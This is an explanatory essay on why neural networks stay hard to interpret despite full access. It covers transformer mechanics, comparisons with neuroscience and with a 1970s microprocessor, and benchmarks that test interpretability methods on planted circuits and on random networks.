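# Why neural networks remain hard to understand when every neuron can be observed and every state reset

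## What full access to a neural network allows, and what understanding it would mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and an automatic training procedure sets them. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and the large ones have hundreds of billions of weights. Anyone with the weights can read every one of them, record every intermediate result of a run, change any of those results and run the program again. Even so, nobody can fully explain how a large language model produces its text.

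Interpretability research tries to supply such accounts. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, studies a network's internal computation as well as its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this branch, traces the difficulty to how people build these systems: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the networks "structurally transparent" but says their inner workings "elude understanding".

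### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is probably the easiest complete one to read. Its 200 lines of Python train a transformer with 4,192 weights on 32,000 first names and then produce new ones, such as "karia" and "vialan". Large models have the same core structure.

The program first splits the text into tokens. The 27 tokens in microgpt are the letters of the alphabet and a marker for where a name begins or ends. Large models use around 100,000 tokens, mostly words and pieces of words. The program then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of 16 numbers in microgpt and more than 10,000 in a large model. Microgpt adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every later part of the network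 reads from and adds to.

A layer then adds to this vector twice. If x is the residual stream at the start of the layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, the steps are

y = x + attention(x)

z = y + MLP(y)

and z passes to the next layer.

The first addition comes from attention heads, the only components that move information between positions in the text. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the current position, it compares that position's query with the keys of all positions so far, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. In Karpathy's example of the name "emma", a head at the second "m" might give most of its weight to the "e" and so carry forward the information that a vowel occurred recently. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*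 (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that where a head reads from and what it copies are separable operations with separate weights.

The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, then sets the negative entries to zero or applies a similar nonlinear function. A second matrix multiplication returns the list to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. Microgpt has 64 neurons. A neuron's incoming weights determine what it responds to, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the residual stream when it is active.

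After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass. The program converts the scores to probabilities, draws a token, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass.

Each attention head and MLP only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs so far. For a given input, one can calculate how much each component directly contributed to a token's score. But the sum has many terms. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the number of neurons that have written to the residual stream is a hundred times the number of dimensions in the stream.

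### How training sets the weights

The weights of microgpt begin as random numbers. At each position in a training name, the program computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct next letter. Guessing evenly among 27 tokens gives a loss of about 3.3. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and nudges each weight that way. After 1,000 steps, the loss has fallen to about 2.37 and the samples look like names.

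By then the weights reflect facts about names, such as that many start with a consonant and that "q" and "u" go together, neither of which appears in the code. Given a file of city names instead of first names, the same 200 lines of code produce a generator of city names, with different weights and presumably different internal workings. A person can therefore understand the program completely and still not know what its 4,192 weights do.

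In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares a network's weights to a compiled binary program and its architecture to the virtual machine that runs it. Interpretability is then reverse engineering. The comparison is imperfect because a compiled program usually once had source code with named variables, and a trained network never did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model acquires in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

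### Advantages over neuroscience

Olah's short essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (March 2021) explains why a network should be far easier to study than a brain. Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons, cannot freely choose which, and soon lose access to them. In a network, researchers routinely record every neuron on millions of inputs. The recordings contain no noise, the neurons do not tire, and researchers who forgot to measure something can go back to the same neurons.

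Researchers also have an artificial network's weights, which give the strength and sign of every connection. A connectome, the map of which neurons in a brain connect to which, leaves out how strong the connections are and even whether they excite or inhibit. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that the full wiring map of the tiny worm *C. elegans* was not enough to describe how its nervous system produces its behaviour. The missing connection strengths may explain why the worm's map was not enough, but they can't explain why artificial networks are hard to understand, because their connection strengths are known.

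Olah's point about numbers applies less well to large language models. Image networks repeat the same detector across the whole picture, so they have few distinct neurons. The early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 have about 1,000, while the human primary visual cortex has some 150 million neurons. A patient team can examine 1,000 neurons one by one. A large language model also reuses its weights at every position in the text, but it would still have four million distinct neurons by Karpathy's round figures of 10,000 dimensions and 100 layers, with four neurons per dimension in each layer.

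Full access also lets researchers make a stimulus to order. Starting from random noise, a program adjusts an image step by step to raise one neuron's activation. If a complete dog's head emerges, the neuron presumably responds to dogs' heads. If only an eye emerges, it probably responds to eyes, and was active on photographs of dogs because they contain eyes. Olah treated this as a way to tell cause from correlation, with a caveat about the constraints that keep such images looking natural. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites later work showing that these visualisations can look compelling yet be only weakly related to the computation they are meant to explain.

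Researchers can also intervene in a network more easily than in a brain. Neuroscientists can use light to silence or excite neurons in an animal, which was a major advance in their field. In a network, ablation (switching a component off, or replacing its activation with a neutral value) takes a line or two of code. Olah's examples of intervention include removing the trees from generated images, making a game-playing agent blind to one kind of enemy while its other skills survived, and rebuilding a large piece of a network by hand and splicing it into the original. Every laboratory can also work on the identical network, which is impossible with mice because no two share a neuron. Anyone who studies InceptionV1 can look up neuron 447 in layer 4c and find the same car detector.

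The essay only touches on what may be the greatest advantage, the exact reset. Karpathy describes the transformer as a "stateless function". The scores for the next token depend only on the current token, its position, the weights, and the keys and values stored from earlier positions. Restoring these reproduces the same scores, practical limits on large systems aside. A researcher can therefore stop a model forty words into an answer, save the state, and compute the next step once with a given neuron on and once with it off. Any difference comes from that one change. No animal experiment allows this, because making a choice changes a mouse's brain and researchers can't restore its earlier state. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of a conference where Olah gave the keynote, acknowledges this advantage and concludes that if parts of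 a language model turn out to be impossible to understand, that is a bad sign for understanding the brain.

### Five things "understanding" can mean

With this much access, an experimenter can answer nearly any question about what happens when part of the network is changed. It is less clear which answers add up to understanding. He et al. borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of describing a system that processes information. At the computational level, a cash register performs addition. At the algorithmic level, it may work in decimal, adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, it may use gears or silicon. Someone who knows that the register adds does not necessarily know whether it works in decimal or binary.

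Marr's levels sort descriptions by the question they answer. Hu and colleagues instead ask which claims a given kind of evidence supports. They separate information that is present from information the network uses, causal relevance from causal role, and the roles of single parts from the organisation of the whole. Adding prediction gives five things a person might mean by understanding. To see how much these differ, suppose that a neuron in the middle of a language model activates strongly on "Lagos", "Osaka", "Lima" and "Florence", and hardly at all on words that do not name cities.

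A researcher records this neuron on a million sentences and trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. The probe separates city names from other words almost perfectly. Once the researcher has ruled out simpler explanations, such as capital letters or a preceding "in", this shows that information about cities is present at this point in the network. Hu and colleagues argue that even choosing to study a single neuron is a hypothesis. Neuroscientists could still decode an animal's task from its prefrontal cortex after they had excluded all the individually selective neurons. The city neuron might likewise be just one noticeable member of a group of neurons that carries the information.

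Decoding information from a layer does not show that later layers use it. Hu and colleagues cite language models that encode grammatical properties their task never required, and studies of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many brain areas, although only some of those areas predicted how people categorised it. People have long confused the two in brain imaging, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that linear probes are essentially the same method as one that neuroscientists apply to brain scans. To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene. If ablating the city neuron cuts the probability of "airport" from 60% to 35% in sentences where a city name has just made that word likely, that is evidence that the network depends on the neuron.

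The size of such an effect is hard to interpret, however. Abruptly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the region recover, because the abrupt silencing had upset other circuits downstream. Networks also have the opposite problem. After researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. The city neuron could therefore contribute a lot even if the measured drop is small, and a large drop could be partly due to disruption to other parts of the network.

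Suppose the drop is real. What does the neuron do? At least three stories fit:

- It directly raises the scores of words like "airport" and "mayor".
- It marks the position as a place, and a later attention head uses the mark to fetch the city's name when the text needs it again.
- It suppresses the reading of words like "Florence" and "Sydney" as people's names.

Ablation hurts performance under all three explanations, so more ablation of the same sort will not distinguish them. Researchers need an experiment for which the explanations predict different results. If the first is right, the effect should survive when the researcher holds every later component at its original value. If the second is right, the effect should appear further along in the text and vanish when the researcher blocks the head in question. If the third is right, performance on "Florence" should suffer and performance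 on "Lagos" should hardly change. Hu and colleagues ask for this kind of test, in which researchers name the operation a component is supposed to perform and derive where and when its effects should appear and what should stay the same.

A list of parts with their roles still does not show how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give the example of mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neural activity on both sides of a frontal motor area predicted the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each side could evidently hold the plan alone and restore the other, which neither experiment would have shown by itself. The city neuron might have a similar partner in a later layer. Silencing either one would then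 change little, while silencing both would change a lot. Researchers would have to measure the partner while the city neuron was silenced to learn whether it always contributes or does so only when the city neuron is silent.

One example of this fourth kind of evidence comes from Anthropic, which asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found internal features (patterns of activation that correspond to some property of the input) for Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This establishes the order of the steps as well as which features are involved. Anthropic also reports that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

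The fifth meaning is the ability to predict what the network will do on new inputs. Any map of the city neuron's role and partners comes from sentences the researcher chose, and it may not hold for city names in lower case, Finnish case endings, Paris Hilton or a town in a fantasy novel. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict how a model will behave on a related input. The observer makes predictions with and without the explanation, and a faithful explanation should improve them. The paper applies this test to explanations that language models write about themselves, but a researcher could also apply it to an explanation of a neuron.

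*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that knowledge of a mechanism can pass such a test. It uses five tasks for which researchers had already located at least part of the mechanism. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and a shifted version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. The paper's strongest method takes the activation that carries the key intermediate variable on a new input and inserts it into runs on familiar inputs that the model had answered correctly. If the answer in those runs reliably changes to match the model's answer on the new input, the model probably computed the variable in its usual way, and its answer on the new input is probably right. On shifted inputs, the method beat earlier methods by an average of 13.84% on AUC-ROC,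 a measure of how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

On familiar inputs the gain was slight at best. The model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its answer, predicted about as well, and using it requires no knowledge of the mechanism. Good prediction on familiar inputs therefore does not show that anyone understands the model. Huang and colleagues also predict only whether an answer will be correct, which is much less than predicting what the model will write.

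### The puzzle

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) describe having all the weights and every elementary operation of networks that classify images and play Go. Yet beyond pointing at the weights, they could not say how an image classifier tells a cat from a dog. Networks have changed a great deal since 2019, but our ability to explain them has changed less. *Understanding Large Language Models* finds that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons.

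Researchers can know every microscopic fact about a neural network, but they still lack an account of it that is short, true and predictive at the same time. The weights are a true and perfectly predictive account, because anybody can run the network and see what comes out, but no one can hold them in mind. The statement "It continues text according to patterns in its training data" is short and true but predicts almost nothing in particular. The claim "This neuron makes the model treat a word as a city" is short and may predict well on every sentence anyone has tried, but it may still be false. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for claims about a network's insides to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Full access makes the first two requirements much easier to meet, but researchers still have to come up with the claims.

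A working network does not guarantee that a short account of it exists. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) equates structure with compressibility. A system has structure if one can write down the process that generates it in fewer bits than the observations take up. Tic-tac-toe is an extreme case. Lillicrap and Kording count 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has no known equivalent, and any handful of rules leaves out many others that would still improve play. Engineers had compressed image classifiers to about 100,000 numbers, but could not readily go further, and the compressed versions were no more readable than the originals. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that much of what such systems contain is a great many facts about the world that no formula generates, such as that balloons are made of rubber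 or foil and that children and clowns often hold them.

The standard reason to hope that a network can be understood without tracking every part comes from physics. Nobody can state the position of every molecule in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict what the gas will do. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this carries over to brains, because gas atoms are interchangeable and keep no history, while each brain cell may be unique and have a memory reaching back to the animal's birth. The neurons of a trained network seem more like the cells than the atoms, since each has its own weights. Still, Lillicrap and Kording do not rule out that someone will one day understand such a network, or that only a future superhuman intelligence will. Failing to find an explanation would settle the question only if the search methods were known to find one where it exists.

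## Testing the methods on systems whose workings are already known

The obvious way to check a search method is to run it on a system that someone already understands. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a computer chip from the 1970s.

### A chip with every transistor exposed

The 6502 and a nearly identical chip ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari game console. A team called Visual6502 had stripped the casing off several chips, photographed the silicon and worked out how the 6502's 3,510 transistors connect. Their simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as the brain of an animal with three behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was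 too slow for anyone to play, so each behaviour was the first ten seconds of a game starting up.

An engineer explains this chip as a repeating cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into electrical signals that switch other parts on and off, and executes it. If the instruction is to add two registers (small stores that hold one byte each), the signals route the registers' contents to the arithmetic unit, which adds them. The arithmetic unit contains one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. This explanation, which undergraduates learn, covers any program the chip could run. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of it their methods would recover.

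The first analysis used an algorithm built to find cell types in brain tissue to group the transistors around three registers by how they connect. The groups made some sense. One held the transistors that store a value between ticks of the clock, and two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "types" were a blend of local and chip-wide wiring patterns, and they did not reveal the cycle.

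Jonas and Kording then lesioned the chip, the equivalent of ablation. They forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. The lesion made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors in the chip.) No transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong, but some of the 186 were necessary only for that game, which would look like a discovery in a brain. Each is part of something general, such as an adder, and presumably one game happened to need that part during start-up when the others did not. Testing a fourth game would probably have changed which transistors seemed specific to one game.

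Recordings misled them in a similar way. Neuroscientists often plot tuning curves, which show how strongly a neuron fires as some property of what an animal sees varies. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on in the 100 time steps before a pixel appeared, and plotted the count against the pixel's brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single peak like a textbook neuron's. Yet none of the five they displayed is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The curves probably reflect stages of the game, which differ in both what the chip is doing and what is on the screen.

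Looking at many transistors together did not help much. Most pairs among 64 of them were almost uncorrelated, but the transistors were not independent. When Jonas and Kording shuffled the data to make them independent, the pattern of how many switched on at once changed completely. Neuroscientists had found the same mixture of weak pairwise correlation and strong overall coordination in real neurons, and hoped that it would reveal how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions. Jonas and Kording also averaged activity over patches of the chip to imitate what electrodes and scanners pick up from brain tissue. The averages showed region-specific rhythms that were by-products of the computation.

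Another test applied Granger causality analysis to the patches. One signal "Granger-causes" another if its past helps predict the other better than the other's own past does alone. Some of the links it found were correct: the decoder does affect the status bits, and the registers do affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for Donkey Kong, the analysis linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Without the engineer's diagram, a researcher could not have identified these errors.

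Finally, Jonas and Kording analyzed all 3,510 transistors at once. They used dimension reduction to describe the thousands of activity traces as mixtures of six underlying ones, then compared those six with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but Jonas and Kording could make the match only because they already had the list of signals. Knowing that the chip has a clock and sometimes writes to memory also doesn't explain how it adds.

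The results looked a lot like published findings about brains, and most were accurate as descriptions of the data. The tuning curves and the six components showed that information was present, and the lesions showed which transistors the games needed. No analysis identified the role of a part or the organisation of the whole, which the engineer's account describes.

The study shows that complete recordings and standard analyses together can fail on a system that has a perfectly good explanation, but not that every use of complete access would fail. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled the code, for example by making the chip repeat one addition over and over. They did not try this, and they note that nobody can do the equivalent with an animal. With a language model it is routine, because the researcher writes the prompt. They also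 think that a better theory would have helped, since anyone who knows that chips contain adders can look for one.

### Is a chip a fair test?

A small team designed the 6502 chip in a few years, in modules, so that people could understand it. Brains evolved and neural networks are trained without that aim. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that we do not know whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise a brain. A typical neuron also has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and brains do far more in parallel, so methods that fail on a chip might still work on a brain.

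Jonas and Kording accept these differences and warn against generalising from processors to brains, but they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It is deterministic, it has one kind of element where a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and experimenters can do anything they like to it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on brains. Their argument seems right for lesions and tuning curves, whose problems (general-purpose parts, and activity that varies with something else) aren't specific to transistors. It is less convincing for dimension reduction, because they used a linear method, which suits smooth, distributed activity better than switches that are either on or off.

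*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes artificial neural networks as a test bed, which avoids much of the objection. An artificial neuron, like a real one, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and transforms it nonlinearly, and the network learns its task instead of following a design. The network only has to satisfy the assumptions of the tool being tested. It doesn't have to work the way a brain does, just as a good tool should work on two animal species that solve a task differently. When an analysis of a brain leaves something unexplained, researchers can attribute the gap to an unrecorded region or an unmeasured chemical. They can't do this with an artificial network, because they have recorded everything in it.

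The drawback is that nobody knows the right answer, though Lindsay considers this an advantage. People who know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing, and test data that people design tends to contain the tidy mechanisms they already expect. Researchers can instead treat a tool's output as a hypothesis and run an experiment that could refute it. Lindsay cites one case where work on artificial networks corrected an intuition from neuroscience by showing that neurons with strong, clean tuning matter less for performance than their prominence in the literature suggests.

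Experiments of this kind can show that an explanation is wrong. They are less useful when a tool finds nothing, because the tool may be weak or there may be nothing simple to find. Telling these cases apart requires testing the tool on a neural network whose workings are already known.

### Transformers with a planted answer

Researchers can make a network whose workings are known by writing the algorithm first. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do, and *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Because the compiler sets every weight, researchers know the purpose of each one. For example, one program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled transformer, one component marks each token with a 1 if it is an "x"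 and a 0 otherwise, and an attention head then averages the marks.

The compiled model hardly resembles a trained network. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and no two features overlap. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), which tested a discovery method on four Tracr programs, notes that the compiled model also does only one task, so researchers cannot compare inputs that use the circuit with inputs that leave it idle.

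In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to follow Tracr's programs. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the new network and trained the network on three goals at once, the first of which was to give the right output.

The second goal uses activation patching. On the input "x a a b" the program's final answer is 1/4, and on "a x x b" it is 2/4. If the program runs on "x a a b" but uses the marks it would have computed for "a x x b", it answers 2/4. The training program performs the same swap on the network, running it on "x a a b" but overwriting the activation of the component assigned to marking with its value from "a x x b". If the network does not then answer 2/4, training adjusts the weights. After many such swaps, the assigned component carries the marks.

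Other components could still be contributing to the answer. Gupta and colleagues addressed this with the third goal. They swapped activations in components that had no assigned role and penalised the network if its answer changed. They trained until the main models passed both kinds of swap on every validation example. Networks trained without the third goal failed the check because components outside the intended circuit affected the output.

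The collection has 86 transformers, of which 85 follow RASP programs and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had reported in the language model GPT-2. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their average, only components in the planted circuit mattered, but when they replaced them with zeros, a method called zero ablation, some others did too. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers distrust zero ablation.

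Gupta and colleagues tested five discovery methods on 16 models with planted circuits. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best method was ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and discards those whose replacement barely changes the output. A faster method that estimates these effects from gradients (the slopes that training also uses) did about as well when it averaged the gradients over several steps, but poorly without the averaging. The poor result may be partly an artefact, because training to perfection had left these models with very small gradients.

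Earlier comparisons of ACDC with another method, subnetwork probing, found little difference between them on circuits that people had worked out by hand. On planted circuits, the difference was clear (p ≈ 0.0004). Knowing the correct answer helps because two methods can look equally good when they are judged against someone's best guess.

Two newer methods are competitive with these older ones. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a network to recognise circuits from examples. They planted circuits from 30 further programs to get more examples, but only 8 passed their check, so planting is not easy either. On 16 held-out cases, their recogniser had a median AUROC of 0.946. A second method, which they adapted and fitted separately to each case, reached 0.950.

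Those scores are good, but AUROC can make a method look more accurate than it is when circuits are sparse, as they are here. If 50 of a thousand connections belong to the circuit, a score of 0.95 is compatible with a cutoff that correctly selects 43 of them but wrongly selects 95 others. A recogniser trained on planted circuits may also have learned to detect traces of the planting procedure, which ordinary networks would lack. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to this artificial setting.

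Researchers have no true circuit to compare with in an ordinary network, so they rely on faithfulness. They keep the proposed circuit, replace all other activations with ones from another prompt, averages or zeros, and measure how close the output stays to the original. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score. They created many variants of equal size from ten InterpBench circuits and four published language-model circuits by swapping some components for others. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit that more often matched the full model's answer on new prompts also had the higher score.

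The score was usually higher for the better variant. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the worse variant scored higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs on the InterpBench tasks and in 4.4% to 7.8% on the language-model tasks. Errors were much more common when the replacements were zeros. On a task where a model has to complete a year so that it falls after an earlier one, the score was wrong for 53% of pairs, slightly worse than chance. On one InterpBench task, it was wrong in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

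Geng and colleagues attribute this to replacing activations, which gives the components inside the circuit inputs they would never receive in the intact model. A circuit can then score well because it happens to cope with those inputs. As evidence, they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 cases where errors persisted, which corrected 96 of them. Their own standard for a better circuit also depends on replacing activations, in this case with values from other prompts. A circuit that meets this standard reproduces the model's answers under those conditions, but it may not be the mechanism the intact model uses.

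Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted features instead of circuits. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them together to make each artificial activation. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these activations. An SAE is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and they gave each one the true dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, three designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the planted features, and one of the three found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, called TopK, found 99.9% of them, which shows that the features could be recovered from these activations.

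In a more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four designs now reproduced 71% of the variation, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. A researcher working with real activations can measure the variation reproduced but not the share of features found, because the true features are unknown.

All these tests use small or artificial systems. Each InterpBench model runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model does thousands of things with the same weights. Some tests do use ordinary language models, but with hidden pathways that researchers have planted. Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as a minimum, because a method that cannot find the circuit in a tiny network is unlikely to find one in a large model. A high score is weaker evidence than a low one, because it shows only that the method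 works when there is a compact circuit to find. Nobody planted a circuit in GPT-2, so it may not contain a compact one.

### Networks that have learned nothing

As the opposite control, researchers can run a method on a network with no learned mechanism, either an untrained network with random weights or a trained one whose weights have been scrambled. If the method still produces an interesting result, it would probably produce that result on any network.

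*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the data in the usual way. They found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations in the photographs. A scan consists of many thousands of small volumes, and at the customary 5% threshold about one in twenty will appear significant by chance. The researchers deliberately left this uncorrected, as many others did at the time.

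Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has produced false findings like the brain scan that appeared to show activity in a dead salmon. They cite a 2018 test of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. The maps still looked plausible after the experimenters had randomised the network's weights. One likely reason is that the outlines of objects show up in the map whatever the weights are, and a viewer who sees the outline of a bird assumes that the network based its answer on the bird.

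Méloux and colleagues trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer. They then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the results for the real BERT were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies at any layer. Probes can work on a random network because its layers scramble their input but do not erase it. The activations still reflect which words the review contains, so a probe can learn that "awful" is a sign of a negative review.

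The probe on the random network correctly detects information about sentiment, but this doesn't show that the network learned to compute it. Comparing trained networks with random ones helps show what was learned, and the trained networks sometimes do better. Probes identified parts of speech more accurately from BERT's middle layers than from the random versions, though by a much smaller margin than over guessing. In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model called Pythia-160m. The vectors for the words alone gave an R² of about 0.45 (where 1 is perfect prediction). Passing them through random layers lowered this to 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Pythia seems to have learned something about geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

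SAEs raise a harder problem, because people use them to find out what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of the same models. They had a language model describe each feature, then tested whether the description could be used to identify the words on which the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially for the larger models. The scores fell to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so that even two occurrences of "cat" had unrelated vectors.

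The features did differ, however. In the random models, a typical feature was active on one or a few particular words, at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represent something more abstract. The standard score does not reflect this difference, because "active on the word *cat*" can describe a feature very well even if the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues suggest that ordinary text already has a sparse structure, with each word or idea appearing rarely, and that random layers preserve or strengthen it. They leave open which of these explains the result.

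Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They froze parts of it at their random starting values, or let them change only a little, and trained the rest on real activations from the language models Gemma and Llama. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on how well a language model could describe their features, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, against 0.72. In the loosest version, though, a feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for a good deal of learning.

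Some methods do pass when tested on random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in small groups of a model's own dimensions, without training an SAE. Its search found none of 175 features above its threshold in random versions of two models, and 11 in a random version of a third. An unsupervised version produced one candidate in 600 attempts, and it was plainly noise, active on words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed". The paper used only one random draw per model, but its results show that interpretability methods do not inevitably find meaning in random networks.

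Méloux and colleagues want researchers to make such comparisons a routine statistical test. A researcher picks a measure of success, such as a probe's accuracy, and applies the entire method to the real network and to B randomised ones. If k of the randomised networks do at least as well as the real one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real result, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches.

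Different control networks rule out different explanations for a finding. Scrambling every weight tests whether training mattered. Keeping the learned word vectors and scrambling only the layers, as in the geography test, shows what the layers add. A partly trained copy shows whether the finding depends on the later stages of training. Beating chance usually rules out only the least interesting alternative, so Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to state which alternatives they have ruled out.

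They also call this test a low bar, and give a small example of what it misses. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. With B switched off, A alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and with A switched off, so does B. "The circuit is A" and "the circuit is B" therefore both pass the faithfulness test. Both are equally simple, and no comparison with random networks can distinguish them. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 refutes the B-only explanation, because the output becomes 1, and setting B to 1 refutes the A-only explanation in the same way. The right experiment is easy to find here, but finding it takes most of the effort in a network with millions of components and backups that operate only in some contexts.

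### Why the worm is a weaker test

The worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, is the nearest thing in biology to a network with a complete diagram. Biologists mapped its wiring decades ago, and Jonas and Kording compare their chip to it in scale and specialisation. Destroying a single neuron can visibly change the worm's behaviour, much as destroying a single transistor in the chip can stop a game. But the worm's wiring map doesn't show what each neuron does with its inputs, as a transistor diagram does for each transistor. It also left out the strengths of the connections and how neurons influence one another through chemicals that spread beyond them, an influence nobody measured for a long time. Researchers therefore can't separate the difficulty of understanding the worm from the lack of data about it, as they can with an artificial network. Lindsay notes that experimenters have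 far more access to such a network than even to *C. elegans*.

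## Recording what individual neurons respond to

Even with this much access, the recordings are hard to use. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, so running it on a million tokens of text produces about 307 billion activations, and nobody could learn much by reading them in order. Studies usually summarize each neuron's activations in a sentence or so.

### From activations to a description

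The researcher runs the model on a large collection of text and records the passages that activate each neuron most strongly. If a neuron's top twenty passages all mention cities, the researcher describes the neuron as responding to "names of cities". This description is a guess, and the researcher has to test it on other passages. If it is correct, the neuron should be active where the description fits and inactive elsewhere.

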